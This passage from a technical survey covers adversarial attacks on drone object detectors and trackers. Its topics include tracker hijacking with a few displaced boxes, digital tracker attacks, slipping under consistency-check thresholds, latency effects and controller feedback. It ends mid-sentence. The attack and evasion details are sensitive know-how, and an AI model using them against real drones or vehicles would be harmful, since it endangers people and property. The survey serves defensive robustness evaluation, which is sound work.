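$$x_{\text{new}}=\hat{x}+K(z-\hat{x}).$$

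The gain $K$ is between 0 and 1. A low gain smooths out small errors in the boxes but slows recovery once the track is wrong. The filter corrects the velocity in a similar way, so a single displaced box can send the track in the wrong direction. Later predictions will continue in that direction until new detections correct the velocity.

**Creation and deletion.** A tracker starts a new track only after several detections and ends an old one only after a number of misses. Jia and colleagues take settings from earlier work that amount to 6 detections and 60 misses at 30 frames per second. With these settings, the tracker can bridge two seconds of misses, but it can also keep a false track for two seconds, and it needs a fifth of a second to start tracking a car it has lost.

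A tracker that follows a single object often has no separate detector. It stores a picture of the target from the first frame, called the template, and looks for a match in a patch of the next frame around the target's last known position. The box it finds determines where it searches next. A small error does no harm if the target is still inside the next search patch. Once the target is outside, the basic method has no way to find it again, and the tracker may start following something else. Some trackers update the template during the flight, which helps when the target turns or the light changes but can also replace the target in the template with background.

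### Errors between neighbouring frames without an attacker

Models also make intermittent errors on ordinary video. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2021), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, built two test sets to measure this, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. From each video they took one random frame, called the anchor, and up to ten frames on either side, about a third of a second each way.

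Neighbouring frames can look different if the camera or object moves quickly. Four trained annotators therefore compared each frame with its anchor and discarded pairs if the motion, background or blur changed significantly, or if a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, was visible in only one frame. They kept about 81% of the pairs, which left 3,139 anchors with a median of 20 similar frames each.

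The metric counts a model as correct only if it classifies every frame in the set correctly. For $N$ anchors $a_i$ with labels $y_i$, and with $\mathcal{N}_k(a_i)$ as the accepted frames within $k$ frames of the anchor,

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{pm-}k}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{b\in\mathcal{N}_k(a_i)}\mathbf{1}\big[f(b)=y_i\big].$$

This has the same form as robust accuracy, except that it takes the minimum over real video frames instead of perturbations within a budget. Shankar and colleagues define the detection score similarly, by replacing each anchor frame with the neighbour that gives the lowest average precision.

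Across 47 classifiers, accuracy fell by a median of 16 percentage points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10 on YTBB-Robust. Across three detectors, tested only on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, mAP fell by a median of 14 points. The table shows some of the ImageNet-Vid-Robust results, with accuracy for the classifiers and mAP for the detector.

| Model | Anchor frame (%) | Worst neighbour (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
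| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 67.5 | 52.5 | 15.0 |
| ResNet-50, also trained on video frames | 80.8 | 65.7 | 15.1 |
| ResNeXt-101, adversarially trained | 54.3 | 40.8 | 13.5 |
| CLIP, largest version | 95.3 | 89.2 | 6.1 |
| Faster R-CNN detector | 62.8 | 48.8 | 14.0 |

The ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified a similar nearby frame for at least 22% of the anchors it classified correctly. Adversarial training hardly helped, since the model trained that way had a slightly smaller drop but lower accuracy in both columns. (The published table gives its drop as 12.4 points, which doesn't match the two accuracies.) CLIP did much better, which fits the view that its varied training data makes it robust.

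These large drops come partly from picking the worst of about 20 frames. In their 2019 preprint, Shankar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Gu and colleagues, in which the best classifiers lost only about 3% accuracy on frames up to 0.3 seconds away. That experiment used a less strict metric and no human review. A typical neighbouring frame may therefore be only slightly harder to classify than the anchor, even though one of the 20 often produces an error. The 3% drop is the better guide for a tracker that can bridge 60 missed detections. The worst-frame score matters more if the drone acts on single frames, for example by braking as soon as it detects a person.

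The detectors made errors in position as well as label. When Shankar and colleagues scored the boxes without regard to class, Faster R-CNN's score still fell from 76.6% to 64.2%. A misplaced box can harm a tracker more than a missing one, because the tracker may accept it and adjust the track's velocity to fit.

The researchers also checked whether video compression caused the drops. Leaving out the frames that the encoder had predicted from earlier ones reduced the drop for their best fine-tuned model from 14.6 to 10.2 points. They conclude that compression isn't a significant cause, but the check is hard to interpret because it left only 415 of the 1,109 anchors and fewer neighbours for the metric's worst-case calculation.

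None of the footage was selected to represent drones, and the annotators removed the frame pairs with the most motion and blur. A drone's tracker must also process such frames, so intermittent errors could be more common in flight than in these results. An attack test on drone video therefore needs to repeat the same flight without the attack, or it will count ordinary errors as successful attacks.

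### A few attacked frames with lasting effects

Jia and colleagues tested an attack, which they call tracker hijacking, that exploits the tracker's corrections. It removes a car's true box and produces a similar box slightly to one side. The tracker accepts the false box and gives the track a false velocity. When the attack stops, the detector finds the car again, but the track may already have moved too far for the tracker to match the two. The false track then lasts until the tracker deletes it.

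Jia and colleagues hand-picked 20 dashboard-camera clips from 100 random ones. In ten, they tried to move a parked car's track into the road, and in the other ten, they tried to move the track of a car ahead out of the road. The detector was YOLOv3, and the attack altered a small area on the back of the car in the stored frames. They counted an attack as successful if, after it ended, the tracker could no longer match the car's detected box to any existing track.

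The attack needed two to three consecutive frames on average. One frame was enough in 30% or 50% of clips, depending on the noise setting of the Kalman filter. With three frames, the success rate was nearly 100%. An attack that only made the detector miss the car succeeded in at most about 25% of cases until the number of consecutive misses reached the limit at which the tracker deletes a track.

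A detector test could count a missing box and a displaced box as one failed frame each. However, the tracker repairs most short runs of missing boxes, while a short run of displaced boxes causes a lasting tracking error. Tests that report only how often the detector misses an object will therefore overstate the danger from some attacks and understate it from others.

Jia and colleagues also argue that an attack on the detector alone needs a success rate of over 98% to affect the tracker. They get this from the deletion limit, since 59 misses out of 60 is 98.3%. But deletion depends on whether the misses are consecutive, which the rate doesn't show. An attack that succeeds in only half the frames of a four-second clip would delete the track if all 60 misses came in a row. If misses were independent and occurred at a rate of 98.3%, a given run of 60 frames would be all misses only 36% of the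 time. The figure also changes with the deletion limit. The researchers note that real systems usually have lower limits, and they tested a limit of five misses, for which the same calculation gives 80%.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2023) likewise write in *F&F Attack* that an attacker usually has to fool the detector in several successive frames to affect the tracker. They add that attacks on the association step need fewer frames but may have to be designed for a particular tracker, so Jia and colleagues' result on an IoU-based tracker may not apply to one that also compares appearance.

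These experiments didn't include a drone, a printed patch or a vehicle responding to the false track. A drone told to follow one car could be more exposed to this error than a self-driving car. For the self-driving car, a new track within a fifth of a second is enough to show that something is ahead. But the drone has to identify the car it was following, and the old identity may now be attached to an empty stretch of road.

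### Attacks on drone trackers

The strongest results on drone footage come from a digital attack on single-object trackers. In *Ad2Attack*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2022) shrank the patch of the frame the tracker searches, then enlarged it with a network trained to add a misleading perturbation. They trained this network against one tracker, SiamRPN++, and tested it on seven trackers using three drone video datasets.

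Fu and colleagues report the same two scores as UAV-C: success, which measures how much the predicted and true boxes overlap, and precision, which measures how close their centres are. Their text swaps the two definitions, but their values appear to follow the standard ones. The table gives averages over the three collections.

| Tracker | Success, clean | Success, attacked | Relative loss of success (%) | Relative loss of precision (%) |
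|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SiamGAT | 0.611 | 0.185 | 69.7 | 57.4 |
| SiamCAR | 0.605 | 0.123 | 79.6 | 61.6 |
| SiamMask | 0.596 | 0.334 | 44.0 | 37.6 |
| SiamRPN++ | 0.583 | 0.354 | 39.3 | 32.7 |
| SiamAPN++ | 0.572 | 0.219 | 61.8 | 38.3 |
| SiamAPN | 0.569 | 0.173 | 69.7 | 46.4 |
| HiFT | 0.543 | 0.263 | 51.5 | 45.9 |

The trackers' ranking on clean video doesn't predict their ranking under attack. The rank correlation is about −0.2, which is no clear relation for seven trackers. SiamCAR is second on clean video and last under attack. SiamRPN++ lost the least, even though Fu and colleagues had trained the attack against it. Fu and colleagues suggest that SiamCAR did worst because it locates the target from the same score maps that the attack disturbs. At least in this test, the attack was no weaker against trackers it hadn't been trained on.

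Resizing the patch explains very little of the drop in tracking success. In a control experiment on one of the collections, Fu and colleagues shrank and enlarged the patch in the ordinary way, and SiamAPN's success score fell from 0.516 to 0.503. With the full attack, it fell to 0.170.

The attack ran at 72 frames per second on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a computer small enough for a drone. A network trained beforehand can therefore keep up with live video, but the attacker still needs access to the tracking software.

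Fu and colleagues call the perturbation imperceptible, but they limited it only with a penalty during training. They state no maximum change per pixel, so their results can't be compared with a RobustBench score at 4/255. They also don't report whether the trackers find the target again once the attack stops, which would show how much of the loss comes from continued interference and how much from the tracker searching in the wrong place.

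*WebUAV-3M* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a much larger benchmark of 4,500 drone videos with 3.3 million labelled frames, reports milder effects. One of its special test sets contains 100 videos with adversarial perturbations at several strengths. Most of the 43 trackers tested became only slightly less accurate as the perturbations grew stronger, but TransT and MDNet became markedly less accurate. The paper shows these results only as curves.

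The 43 also include five of Fu and colleagues' trackers (SiamRPN++, SiamMask, SiamCAR, SiamGAT and HiFT), and Zhang and colleagues don't name any of them as badly affected. Differences in perturbation size probably don't explain this. The strongest setting in WebUAV-3M limits the square root of the summed squared changes to 10,000. If that limit applies to a whole frame of 1280 by 720 pixels on the usual scale of 0 to 255, it allows a typical change of about 6 levels per colour value.

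The likelier reason for the small losses is that the attack was generic, which is also Zhang and colleagues' explanation. They built the perturbed videos in advance with a general-purpose method that tries random changes, then ran every tracker on the same videos. A high score on this test set shows that a tracker can cope with perturbations that were not designed for it, but an attacker who targets that tracker could do far more damage.

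The average score over a video also does not show when the tracker failed. In both studies, the tracker starts once from the first frame and runs to the end. The average WebUAV-3M video has 710 frames. A tracker that permanently loses its target at frame 100 can be right in at most 14% of frames, while one that loses it at frame 600 can be right in up to 85%. A drone operator would want to know how long the tracker kept the target and whether it recovered after losing it.

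### Checking consistency over time

Because real objects move smoothly and don't change into other things, a system can look for impossible changes between frames. The simplest defence is a majority vote across frames, which Lu and colleagues suggested in 2017. If an attack succeeds in 40% of frames, a vote over nine frames fails 27% of the time when the successes are independent and 40% of the time when they are perfectly correlated. If the attack succeeds independently in 80% of frames, voting raises the failure rate to 98%.

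Other checks compare detections with predictions. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) uses an object's past motion to predict where it should appear, then checks whether the detections match. The method works on laser scans from cars, but a camera system could make a similar comparison. This approach relies on the earlier track being correct and the attack causing a sudden change.

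PercepGuard, another defence from research on driving, uses the shape and movement of a sequence of boxes to classify an object as a car or a pedestrian. It raises an alarm if the result differs from the detector's label. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which proposes a competing defence, tested PercepGuard on 147 sequences in which an attack made YOLOv3 label cars as pedestrians. PercepGuard had an F1 score of 0.781, where 1 means no missed attacks or false alarms. The competing defence scored 0.812 to 0.834.

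In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), the same defence, PercepGuard, raised an alarm in only 4 of 400 scenes when an attack shifted the boxes slightly and left the labels unchanged. The boxes still moved like a car's, so their motion did not contradict the label. The attack on drones in *FlyTrap* (2025) is also designed to stay consistent across space and time.

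A check can also miss an attack by waiting too long. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) proposes a detector for attacks on driving video that counts only those lasting longer than the tracker's deletion limit, because the tracker should bridge anything shorter. That is reasonable when boxes are missing, but Jia and colleagues' attack needed only two or three frames with displaced boxes, so the detector would miss it.

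On a drone, the camera's own movement makes the limits harder to set. Suppose a check raises an alarm when a box is more than 3 pixels from its predicted position in the detector's input. On the example flight, 3 pixels is 36 cm on the ground. If the tracker accepts each shift in full, an attack that shifts the box by just under 3 pixels in every frame could move the track by more than 10 m in a second without an alarm. But a sudden tilt of 30 degrees per second moves the whole image by nearly 9 pixels per frame and would trigger the alarm with no attacker present. Raising the limit to 9 pixels would stop those false alarms but allow an attacker to shift the box by about a metre per frame. The system could reduce this problem by using its motion sensors to subtract the camera's movement, if the sensors are accurate and nobody is interfering with them.

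False alarms also accumulate quickly in video. A consistency check that wrongly flags one frame in a thousand would raise a false alarm about every 33 seconds at 30 frames per second. Testers therefore need to run the check on ordinary flights with turns, gusts and blur, as well as on attacked video.

The attacked video has to include adaptive attacks, which are designed to mislead the tracker while staying within the limits of the check. An attack made without knowledge of the defence will often cause jumps or label changes by accident, so catching it shows only that the check can detect attacks that weren't designed to evade it. Testers should count an adaptive attack as successful only if it misleads the tracker without triggering the alarm, because a check that misses some attacks may still help by forcing the attacker to make smaller or slower changes.

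## Latency and the limits of onboard computing

A consistency check takes time to run, and so do the detector and tracker it protects. The drone keeps flying while they run, so every bounding box describes a slightly earlier moment. Still-image tests don't measure this delay, so a network that takes 10 seconds to process an image can get the same robust accuracy as one that takes 10 milliseconds.

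### Scoring an answer when it is ready

*Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) proposed a score that accounts for the delay, called streaming accuracy. The test plays a video at normal speed and, at each frame, compares the true bounding boxes with the latest output the system has finished.

Let frame $x_i$ arrive at time $t_i$ with true boxes $y_i$, and let the system finish its $j$-th output $\hat{y}_j$ at time $s_j$. The latest output available at time $t$ has the index

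$$\varphi(t)=\arg\max_{j}\{\,s_j : s_j<t\,\},$$

and the streaming version of AP is

$$\text{AP}_{\text{streaming}}=\text{AP}\Big(\big\{(y_i,\ \hat{y}_{\varphi(t_i)})\big\}_{i=1}^{T}\Big).$$

Ordinary AP instead pairs $y_i$ with the output computed from $x_i$. No real system can produce that output the moment $x_i$ arrives, because computation takes time. At 30 frames per second, a detector that needs 20 ms per frame has its output ready for the next frame, 33 ms later. A detector that needs 50 ms is two frames late and has to skip some frames.

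A detector's output stays in use until the next one replaces it. If the detector takes 100 ms per frame and starts on a new frame as soon as it finishes the last, the boxes in use are between 100 and 200 ms old.

On the example flight, the parked car moves 125 pixels per second across the detector's input. If the drone flies at speed $v$, a perfect box of age $\tau$ is out of place by $v\tau$, and the overlap formula for displaced boxes gives, for a car of length $\ell$,

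$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\ell-v\tau}{\ell+v\tau}.$$

The table shows this for a car parked along the flight path and for one parked across it, where the car's 1.8 m width replaces its length.

| Age of the box (ms) | Distance flown (m) | Shift in the image (pixels) | IoU, car along the path | IoU, car across the path |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 33 | 0.5 | 4.2 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 12.5 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
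| 200 | 3.0 | 25 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 300 | 4.5 | 37.5 | 0 | 0 |

COCO's main score averages AP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Even if every car were parked along the drone's path, an otherwise perfect detector would meet at most seven of these thresholds with boxes 33 ms old, and only the lowest with boxes 100 ms old. A person seen from above is about 4 pixels wide in the resized image, so a 33 ms delay leaves no overlap between the box and the person.

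Flying higher doesn't help, because the car and its shift in the image shrink by the same factor. If the camera also tilts at 30 degrees per second in the direction that adds to the shift, a bounding box that is 100 ms old no longer touches the car.

Some drones can correct part of this error. If the software records when the camera took each frame and tracks how the aircraft has moved since, it can shift the boxes around parked cars to their current positions. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that a system using only images has to model the camera's movement as well as the objects', and that moving objects remain hard to predict even when the vehicle's position is known. Streaming accuracy measured in image pixels may therefore overstate the harm to a drone that makes this correction, at least for stationary objects.

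### The cost of delay on driving video

Li, Wang and Ramanan created the Argoverse-HD dataset by labelling street footage from a car at 30 frames per second. Its validation set has 24 videos with about 15,000 frames. They timed everything on a GTX 1080 Ti, a desktop graphics card that was already a few years old in 2020.

| System | Time per frame (ms) | AP |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accurate detector, scored in the ordinary way | 700 | 38.0 |
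| The same detector, streaming | 700 | 6.2 |
| Fast detector on a frame shrunk to a fifth, streaming | 31 | 6.0 |
| Best single detector (Mask R-CNN, half size), streaming | 57 | 12.0 |
| With scheduling | 57 | 13.0 |
| With scheduling, association and forecasting | 57 | 16.7 |
| The same with a larger input | 93 | 17.8 |
| The same with simulated unlimited processors | – | 20.3 |

The accurate detector was too slow, and the fast one detected almost nothing in its tiny image. The accurate detector lost the largest share of its AP on small objects, where it fell from 17.0 to 0.9, a loss of 95%, compared with 86% for large objects. This matters for drones because almost everything in the example frame is small.

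Scheduling means deciding which frame to process. A detector that finishes halfway between two frames can start at once on a frame that is already 17 ms old, or wait for a fresh one. Li, Wang and Ramanan found that waiting sometimes gives better results. Forecasting helped more. The software linked boxes from successive outputs by their overlap, and a Kalman filter then moved them to where the objects should be by the time of scoring. With forecasting, a slower but more accurate detector became worth its extra delay.

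Some of the gain came from moving image resizing and other preparation from the main processor to the graphics card, which saved 21 ms and raised AP from 10.6 to 12.0. A static test would have shown no change, because the network was the same.

Detectors have since become much faster. In *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2022) used YOLOX-L, which took about 18 ms per frame on a V100, a data-centre processor. It scored 38.3 in ordinary evaluation and 31.2 in streaming evaluation. Because it always finished before the next frame, the entire drop came from being one frame late, and a faster processor couldn't have reduced it under this scoring rule. When they trained the network to predict the objects' positions in the next frame, its streaming score rose to 36.1. A version with larger images, extra training data and optimised software reached 42.3.

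Yang and colleagues also simulated a car driving at twice the speed by using every second frame. The streaming score fell from 31.2 to 24.9 for the ordinary detector and from 36.1 to 33.3 for the predicting one. This is useful for thinking about drones, but the camera was looking along a road, where things straight ahead move slowly in the image. When a drone flies with its camera pointing down, the whole scene moves at once.

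The best evidence on how much a few extra milliseconds reduce detection accuracy comes from *DaDe*, by Jo, Lee and colleagues (2022). They slowed their detectors by running up to three copies on the same computer, with an RTX 3070 Ti graphics processor limited to 80 watts. The table gives streaming AP on Argoverse-HD.

| Mean delay (ms) | YOLOX, no prediction | Yang and colleagues' detector | DaDe |
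|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| About 24 | 31.7 | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| About 39 | 23.0 | 29.1 | 29.8 |
| About 63 | 19.2 | 25.7 | 27.2 |

DaDe uses the delay it has just measured to choose how far ahead to predict, but it recovered only a small part of the loss. YOLOX lost 8.7 points with the first extra 15 ms of delay and only 3.8 more with the next 24 ms. The first increase had a larger effect because it pushed many frames past the 33 ms limit, so their boxes were out of date by two frames instead of one.

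Heat can also make a detector too slow for live video. Jo and colleagues report that their processor slowed to 70% of its normal speed at 90 °C and lost up to half its performance at 100 °C. At 70% speed, a detector that normally takes 24 ms per frame would take about 34 ms, slightly more than the 33 ms available at 30 frames per second. A benchmark run in an air-conditioned office could miss this slowdown.

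Streaming accuracy depends on both the network and the computer running it, which may be one reason researchers don't use it more. *Spiking Neural Networks Incrementally Track Firing-Rate Networks* (2026) uses Argoverse-HD but reports ordinary AP, because the streaming score would require measured processing times and the study counts processing steps independently of hardware. Labelling every frame by hand also takes a lot of work. Li, Wang and Ramanan instead used a slow, accurate detector to produce the "true" boxes. Scores against these boxes had a correlation of 0.9925 with scores against human labels. In a patch test, though, the patch might fool the slow detector too, so the labels would need to come from footage without the patch.

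### Trackers on drone computers

*Predictive Visual Tracking* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) applied the same kind of scoring to drones. It tested eight trackers on three collections of drone video recorded at 30 frames per second, using a Jetson AGX Xavier, the computer that Fu and colleagues used. Each tracker followed one object and had to report its position at the time of every frame.

On DTB70, a dataset with strong camera movement, the fastest version of SiamRPN++ lost 22.9% of its precision when scoring accounted for processing delay. The ResNet-50 version, which ran at 6 frames per second, lost 76.7%, falling from about 0.68 to 0.159. Fu and colleagues' attack reduced SiamRPN++'s precision by 32.7%. The videos differ, so the comparison is rough, but delay alone can harm a tracker's performance more than a strong digital attack.

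A slow tracker's boxes are out of date. It also skips frames, so the object moves further between the frames it processes. On the example flight, the car would move 21 pixels between processed frames if the tracker ran at 6 frames per second, which could take the car outside the area the tracker searches.

*Predictive Visual Tracking* added two forecasts, one to move the search area before the tracker runs and another to correct the box it produces. For the SiamRPN++ version with a small MobileNet backbone, precision on DTB70 was 0.387 without forecasting, 0.430 with the first forecast alone, 0.482 with the second alone and 0.518 with both. Forecasting did not work well for the fastest version, because that tracker already processed every frame and moving its search area could cause errors.

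Li, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *PVT++*, extended the test to 17 trackers and replaced the Kalman filters with a small network that predicts from past motion and the tracker's visual input. Some of these trackers appeared highly accurate under ordinary scoring but lost up to 70% when the researchers counted the delay. The table shows precision on DTB70 with delay included.

| Tracker | Frames per second | No forecasting | Kalman filters | PVT++ |
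|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SiamRPN++, ResNet-50 | 6 | 0.159 | 0.254 | 0.256 |
| SiamMask | 15 | 0.313 | 0.504 | 0.463 |
| SiamGAT | 16 | 0.347 | – | 0.561 |
| SiamRPN++, MobileNet | 21 | 0.387 | 0.518 | 0.536 |

On this collection, the learned predictor barely beat the Kalman filters for the slowest tracker and did worse than they did for SiamMask. Averaged over four collections, it beat them for all three trackers in the comparison, by 0.013 to 0.032 in success score.

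The test also changed which tracker scored best. HiFT has a higher success score than SiamAPN++ on DTB70 under ordinary scoring, but SiamAPN++ is faster and scores higher when delay is counted. Both keep up with the video, so the 2021 test would have treated them as equally late. *PVT++* distinguishes such trackers by allowing a fraction of a frame's delay and averaging the scores over different allowances.

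In flight tests on a drone with the same type of computer, both trackers ran slower than in the benchmark. SiamMask dropped from about 14 frames per second to about 11, and the MobileNet tracker from about 22 to about 15. Other software on the aircraft may have taken some of the processor's time. With prediction, both trackers still kept the centre of the box within 20 pixels of the target.

### Delay before and after the detector

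*PVT++* counts only the tracker's processing time. The camera and the radio link can add much more delay. *FlyPose* (2026), a system that recognises people's poses from the air, flew on a quadrotor with a Jetson AGX Orin, a newer and faster computer than the Xavier. Frames from the camera's network video stream became available about 300 ms after the events they showed. On the example flight, the drone covers 4.5 m in that time, the full length of the car.

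Sending the video off the drone takes even longer. In outdoor tests reported in *Beyond Visual Line of Sight* (2025), a YOLOv11 detector needed 0.3 seconds per image, and compressing and transmitting the image took another 0.8 seconds. A drone flying at 15 m/s would travel 16.5 m in those 1.1 seconds. The researchers also noticed that H.264 compression sometimes affected the detector's confidence, particularly for distant targets.

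Very large images cause long delays even without a radio link. *Understanding Dynamic Scenes at Gigapixel Scale* (2026) deals with drone video whose frames are so large that software takes seconds to load each one, cut it into tiles, run the detector on every tile, merge the results and link them over time. The paper proposes a streaming version of HOTA, a tracking score that weights finding objects and keeping their identities equally. Researchers have therefore begun to build latency into drone benchmarks as well as driving ones.

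These delays affect how much a defence's own processing time matters. An extra 5 ms can lower AP by several points when frames arrive promptly and the detector only just keeps up. It makes little difference when the boxes are already 300 ms old and uncorrected, because they are useless anyway.

### What defences cost in time

Adversarial training adds no delay in flight because it changes the weights but not the number of calculations the network performs. However, training takes longer, and the network is less accurate on clean images, as in the COCO experiments by Li, Chen and Hu.

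Other defences clean up each image before it reaches the detector. In *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection*, Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud (2024) treated a patch as an object that hides part of a vehicle and trained a small network to fill in the hidden part. They trained it on VisDrone images in which they had covered vehicles with ordinary textures, so training used no adversarial patches. The network can work in front of any detector without retraining.

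The researchers tested the defence with seven detectors of 7 to 21 million parameters, a size they consider suitable for drones. Swin-L, the architecture at the top of RobustBench's ImageNet table, has nearly 200 million. Optimised patches covering 20% of each vehicle's bounding box succeeded 84% of the time on average, and the defence cut this to 59%. Plain grey patches had succeeded 53% of the time and random ones 55%, so the defence removed most of the effect of optimisation but left the vehicles about as hard to detect as if they carried random patches.

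The defence added about 4% to the processing time per image. A detector that takes 24 ms would need 1 ms more and still be ready for the next frame, but one that takes 32.5 ms would miss it. Pathak and colleagues don't name the hardware they used for timing, so the percentage could differ on a drone's computer, where the two networks might slow down by different amounts.

The benefit is also less certain than the added processing time. Pathak and colleagues report no test of an adaptive attack on the restoring network and the detector together, and they acknowledge that patterns unlike the training textures would probably get through. They also left out objects covering less than 0.1% of the image, which would exclude cars on the example flight once the drone was above about 94 m. Their physical test, a proof of concept, used 1:50 scale toy cars and about a hundred images.

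Blacking out the patch takes less computation than repainting the vehicle. Pathak and colleagues tried this, using a similar small network to locate the patch, and found it insufficient on its own. Blacking out removes the pattern but leaves part of the vehicle hidden, and their grey-patch results show how much harm that does.

Diffusion-based purification is slower. It adds random noise to the image to drown out the perturbation, then removes the noise with an image-generating network, which can take hundreds of steps per image in the standard method. *Enhancing Resilience, Efficiency, and Trustworthiness of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems (GuardAI)* (Savva, Demirel and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that takes fewer, larger steps and uses a network over 85% smaller. It ran up to 60 times faster than the standard method, on hardware that included a Jetson Xavier NX, a small computer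 that a drone could carry.

The much smaller network had a robust accuracy of 74.3% under a strong adaptive attack, compared with 55.7% for the standard method. Such an improvement from a smaller network is surprising and calls for some caution. Purification is random, so it would be ineligible for Croce and colleagues' leaderboard. But Savva and colleagues used an attack designed for this situation, which averages over the randomness and substitutes an approximation for steps with no usable gradient.

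The paper reports a sixtyfold speed-up but doesn't give the processing time in milliseconds. If the standard method took 6 seconds per image, the faster version would take 100 ms, or three frames of video at 30 frames per second. To finish in 10 ms, the original would have to take no more than 0.6 seconds. The speed-up is real progress, but it isn't enough to show whether the defence could run on live video.

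Jo and colleagues' measurements allow a rough estimate of when a slow defence is worth having. Suppose it adds 15 ms to a 24 ms detector, so that streaming AP without an attack falls from 31.7 to 23.0, as it did for YOLOX. To give the defence its best case, suppose that the attack cuts the undefended detector to zero and has no effect on the defended one. If the attack is present for a fraction $a$ of the flight, the average scores are roughly

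$$31.7\,(1-a)\ \text{without the defence and}\ 23.0\ \text{with it}.$$

The defence gives a net benefit only if $a$ exceeds 27%. A static test would strongly favour it, because the test would show the gain under attack but no loss from the delay. An average over the flight isn't always the right measure, since an operator might accept worse boxes for an hour in return for seeing one person under the landing site. The operator could also switch the defence on only when something looks suspicious, and Savva and colleagues are developing software that picks defences according to the threat and the time available.

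### The network that actually flies

To reach a usable speed on a small computer, developers often compress the network after training. Quantisation stores its weights, and often its intermediate results, with fewer bits. It replaces a weight $w$ by the nearest multiple of a step $s$:

$$w_q = s\cdot\text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right).$$

Eight bits can represent 256 values. If a layer's weights lie between −0.5 and 0.5, those values are about 0.004 apart, so rounding changes each weight by up to 0.002. Pruning removes weights, usually those closest to zero.

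Compressing a network to run on a drone may hardly affect its accuracy on clean images and still affect its robustness, because an attack searches for exactly those inputs on which small differences add up. Savva and colleagues write that compression often reduces robustness. They cite two earlier studies for the finding that adversarial training becomes significantly less effective when developers go from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers, but give no figures. A robustness score for the original network therefore doesn't automatically apply to the compressed one on the drone.

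Rounding in the compressed network makes its gradient zero almost everywhere, so a gradient-based attack may fail and make the network look more robust than it is. Testers can avoid this by computing the perturbation on the original network, or with an approximate gradient, and then applying it to the compressed one.

Compression can also raise streaming accuracy by making the network faster, so it may improve one score and lower the other. Choosing a smaller network involves a similar trade-off. In Yang and colleagues' streaming test on the V100, the large version of YOLOX scored higher than the small one (31.2 versus 26.3) because both kept up with the video. On a computer a third as fast, the large version would take about 55 ms per frame, and the small one might score higher.

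### When delay and attack meet

An attacker could try to slow the detector down instead of making it wrong. Many detectors generate hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes, then compare them in pairs to remove duplicates. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes, from about 5,000 for 100 boxes to 50 million for 10,000. An image that triggers many false candidates can therefore take longer to process. Detectors such as DETR, which output a fixed number of boxes and skip this comparison, don't have this weakness.

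Jo and colleagues' experiment involved no attacker, but it shows how much a slowdown could reduce accuracy. When YOLOX's mean delay rose from 24 to 63 ms, its streaming AP fell by 39%, although the network and its weights were the same. Robust accuracy measured on still images would not have changed. Fu and colleagues' attack on trackers would also cause some delay if it ran on the drone's own computer. It runs at 72 frames per second, or about 14 ms per frame, so a tracker that takes 25 ms would need about 39 ms in total and no longer keep up with the video.

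Forecasting is the most effective remedy for delay, but it may create a new opening for attacks. It relies on the track's estimated velocity, which Jia and colleagues corrupted with two or three displaced boxes. Suppose an attack leaves an error of 2 pixels per frame in that velocity. A system that predicts one frame ahead misplaces the box by 2 pixels. A system that predicts 300 ms ahead, to make up for a slow camera stream, misplaces it by 18 pixels, nearly half the length of the example car. A false velocity would therefore do the most harm on drones with the longest delays, which are also the ones that most need forecasting.

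For this reason, multiplying the loss from delay by the loss from an attack wouldn't reliably estimate their joint effect. None of the latency experiments described here included an attack, and neither Pathak and colleagues nor Savva and colleagues report streaming accuracy for their defences. The GuardAI project, which runs until September 2027, plans drone trials with physical patches, altered video and radio jamming. Savva and colleagues intend to measure the time from detecting an attack to countering it, the share of attacks defeated, and the rates of false alarms and missed attacks.

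## From wrong boxes to wrong flight: feedback through the controller

A drone set to follow a person steers by the tracker's box. If the box is wrong, the drone flies to the wrong place and its camera films the next frames from there. The scores described so far do not reflect this effect because they come from open-loop tests, which use recorded video, so the tracker's output cannot change the camera's path. In a closed-loop test, that output moves the camera.

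### How a box becomes a flight command

*FlyTrap*, a University of California, Irvine study of attacks on follow-me drones, describes their usual control scheme. An inner loop in the flight controller keeps the aircraft stable, while an outer loop converts the tracker's box into movement commands. The outer loop keeps the box centred in the picture by turning the drone, shifting it sideways or changing its height, and keeps the box at its initial size by flying the drone forwards or backwards.

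Suppose a camera with a focal length of 3,000 pixels, as on the example flight, looks level at a person 1.7 m tall who stands 12 m away. The person is 425 pixels tall in the picture. If $s_0$ is the height of the box at the starting distance $d_0$ and $s$ is its height now, the controller can estimate the current distance as $\hat d=d_0\,s_0/s$. A proportional controller, the simplest kind, makes each command proportional to the error it measures:

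$$v=k\,(\hat d-d_0),\qquad \omega=k_\psi\,\frac{u}{f}.$$

Here $v$ is the forward speed, $\omega$ is the turning rate, $u$ is the distance in pixels between the centre of the box and the centre of the image, $f$ is the focal length, and $k$ and $k_\psi$ are gains that set how strongly the drone reacts.

With $k_\psi$ at 1 per second, a box 300 pixels right of center makes the drone turn right at about 6 degrees per second. If the box is correct, the turn brings the person back to the center and the command falls to zero. But if an attack keeps the box 300 pixels right of center wherever the camera points, the drone keeps turning, and a person who started in the center leaves the frame after about six seconds.

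A wrong box can also affect the tracker directly. The trackers in *FlyTrap* use the size of the last box to set how much of the picture they search next, so a box that is too small also shrinks the search area.

### A small steady error and a large brief one

Suppose an attack makes the box $\rho$ times its proper height. The controller then estimates the distance as $d/\rho$, and the true distance changes at the rate

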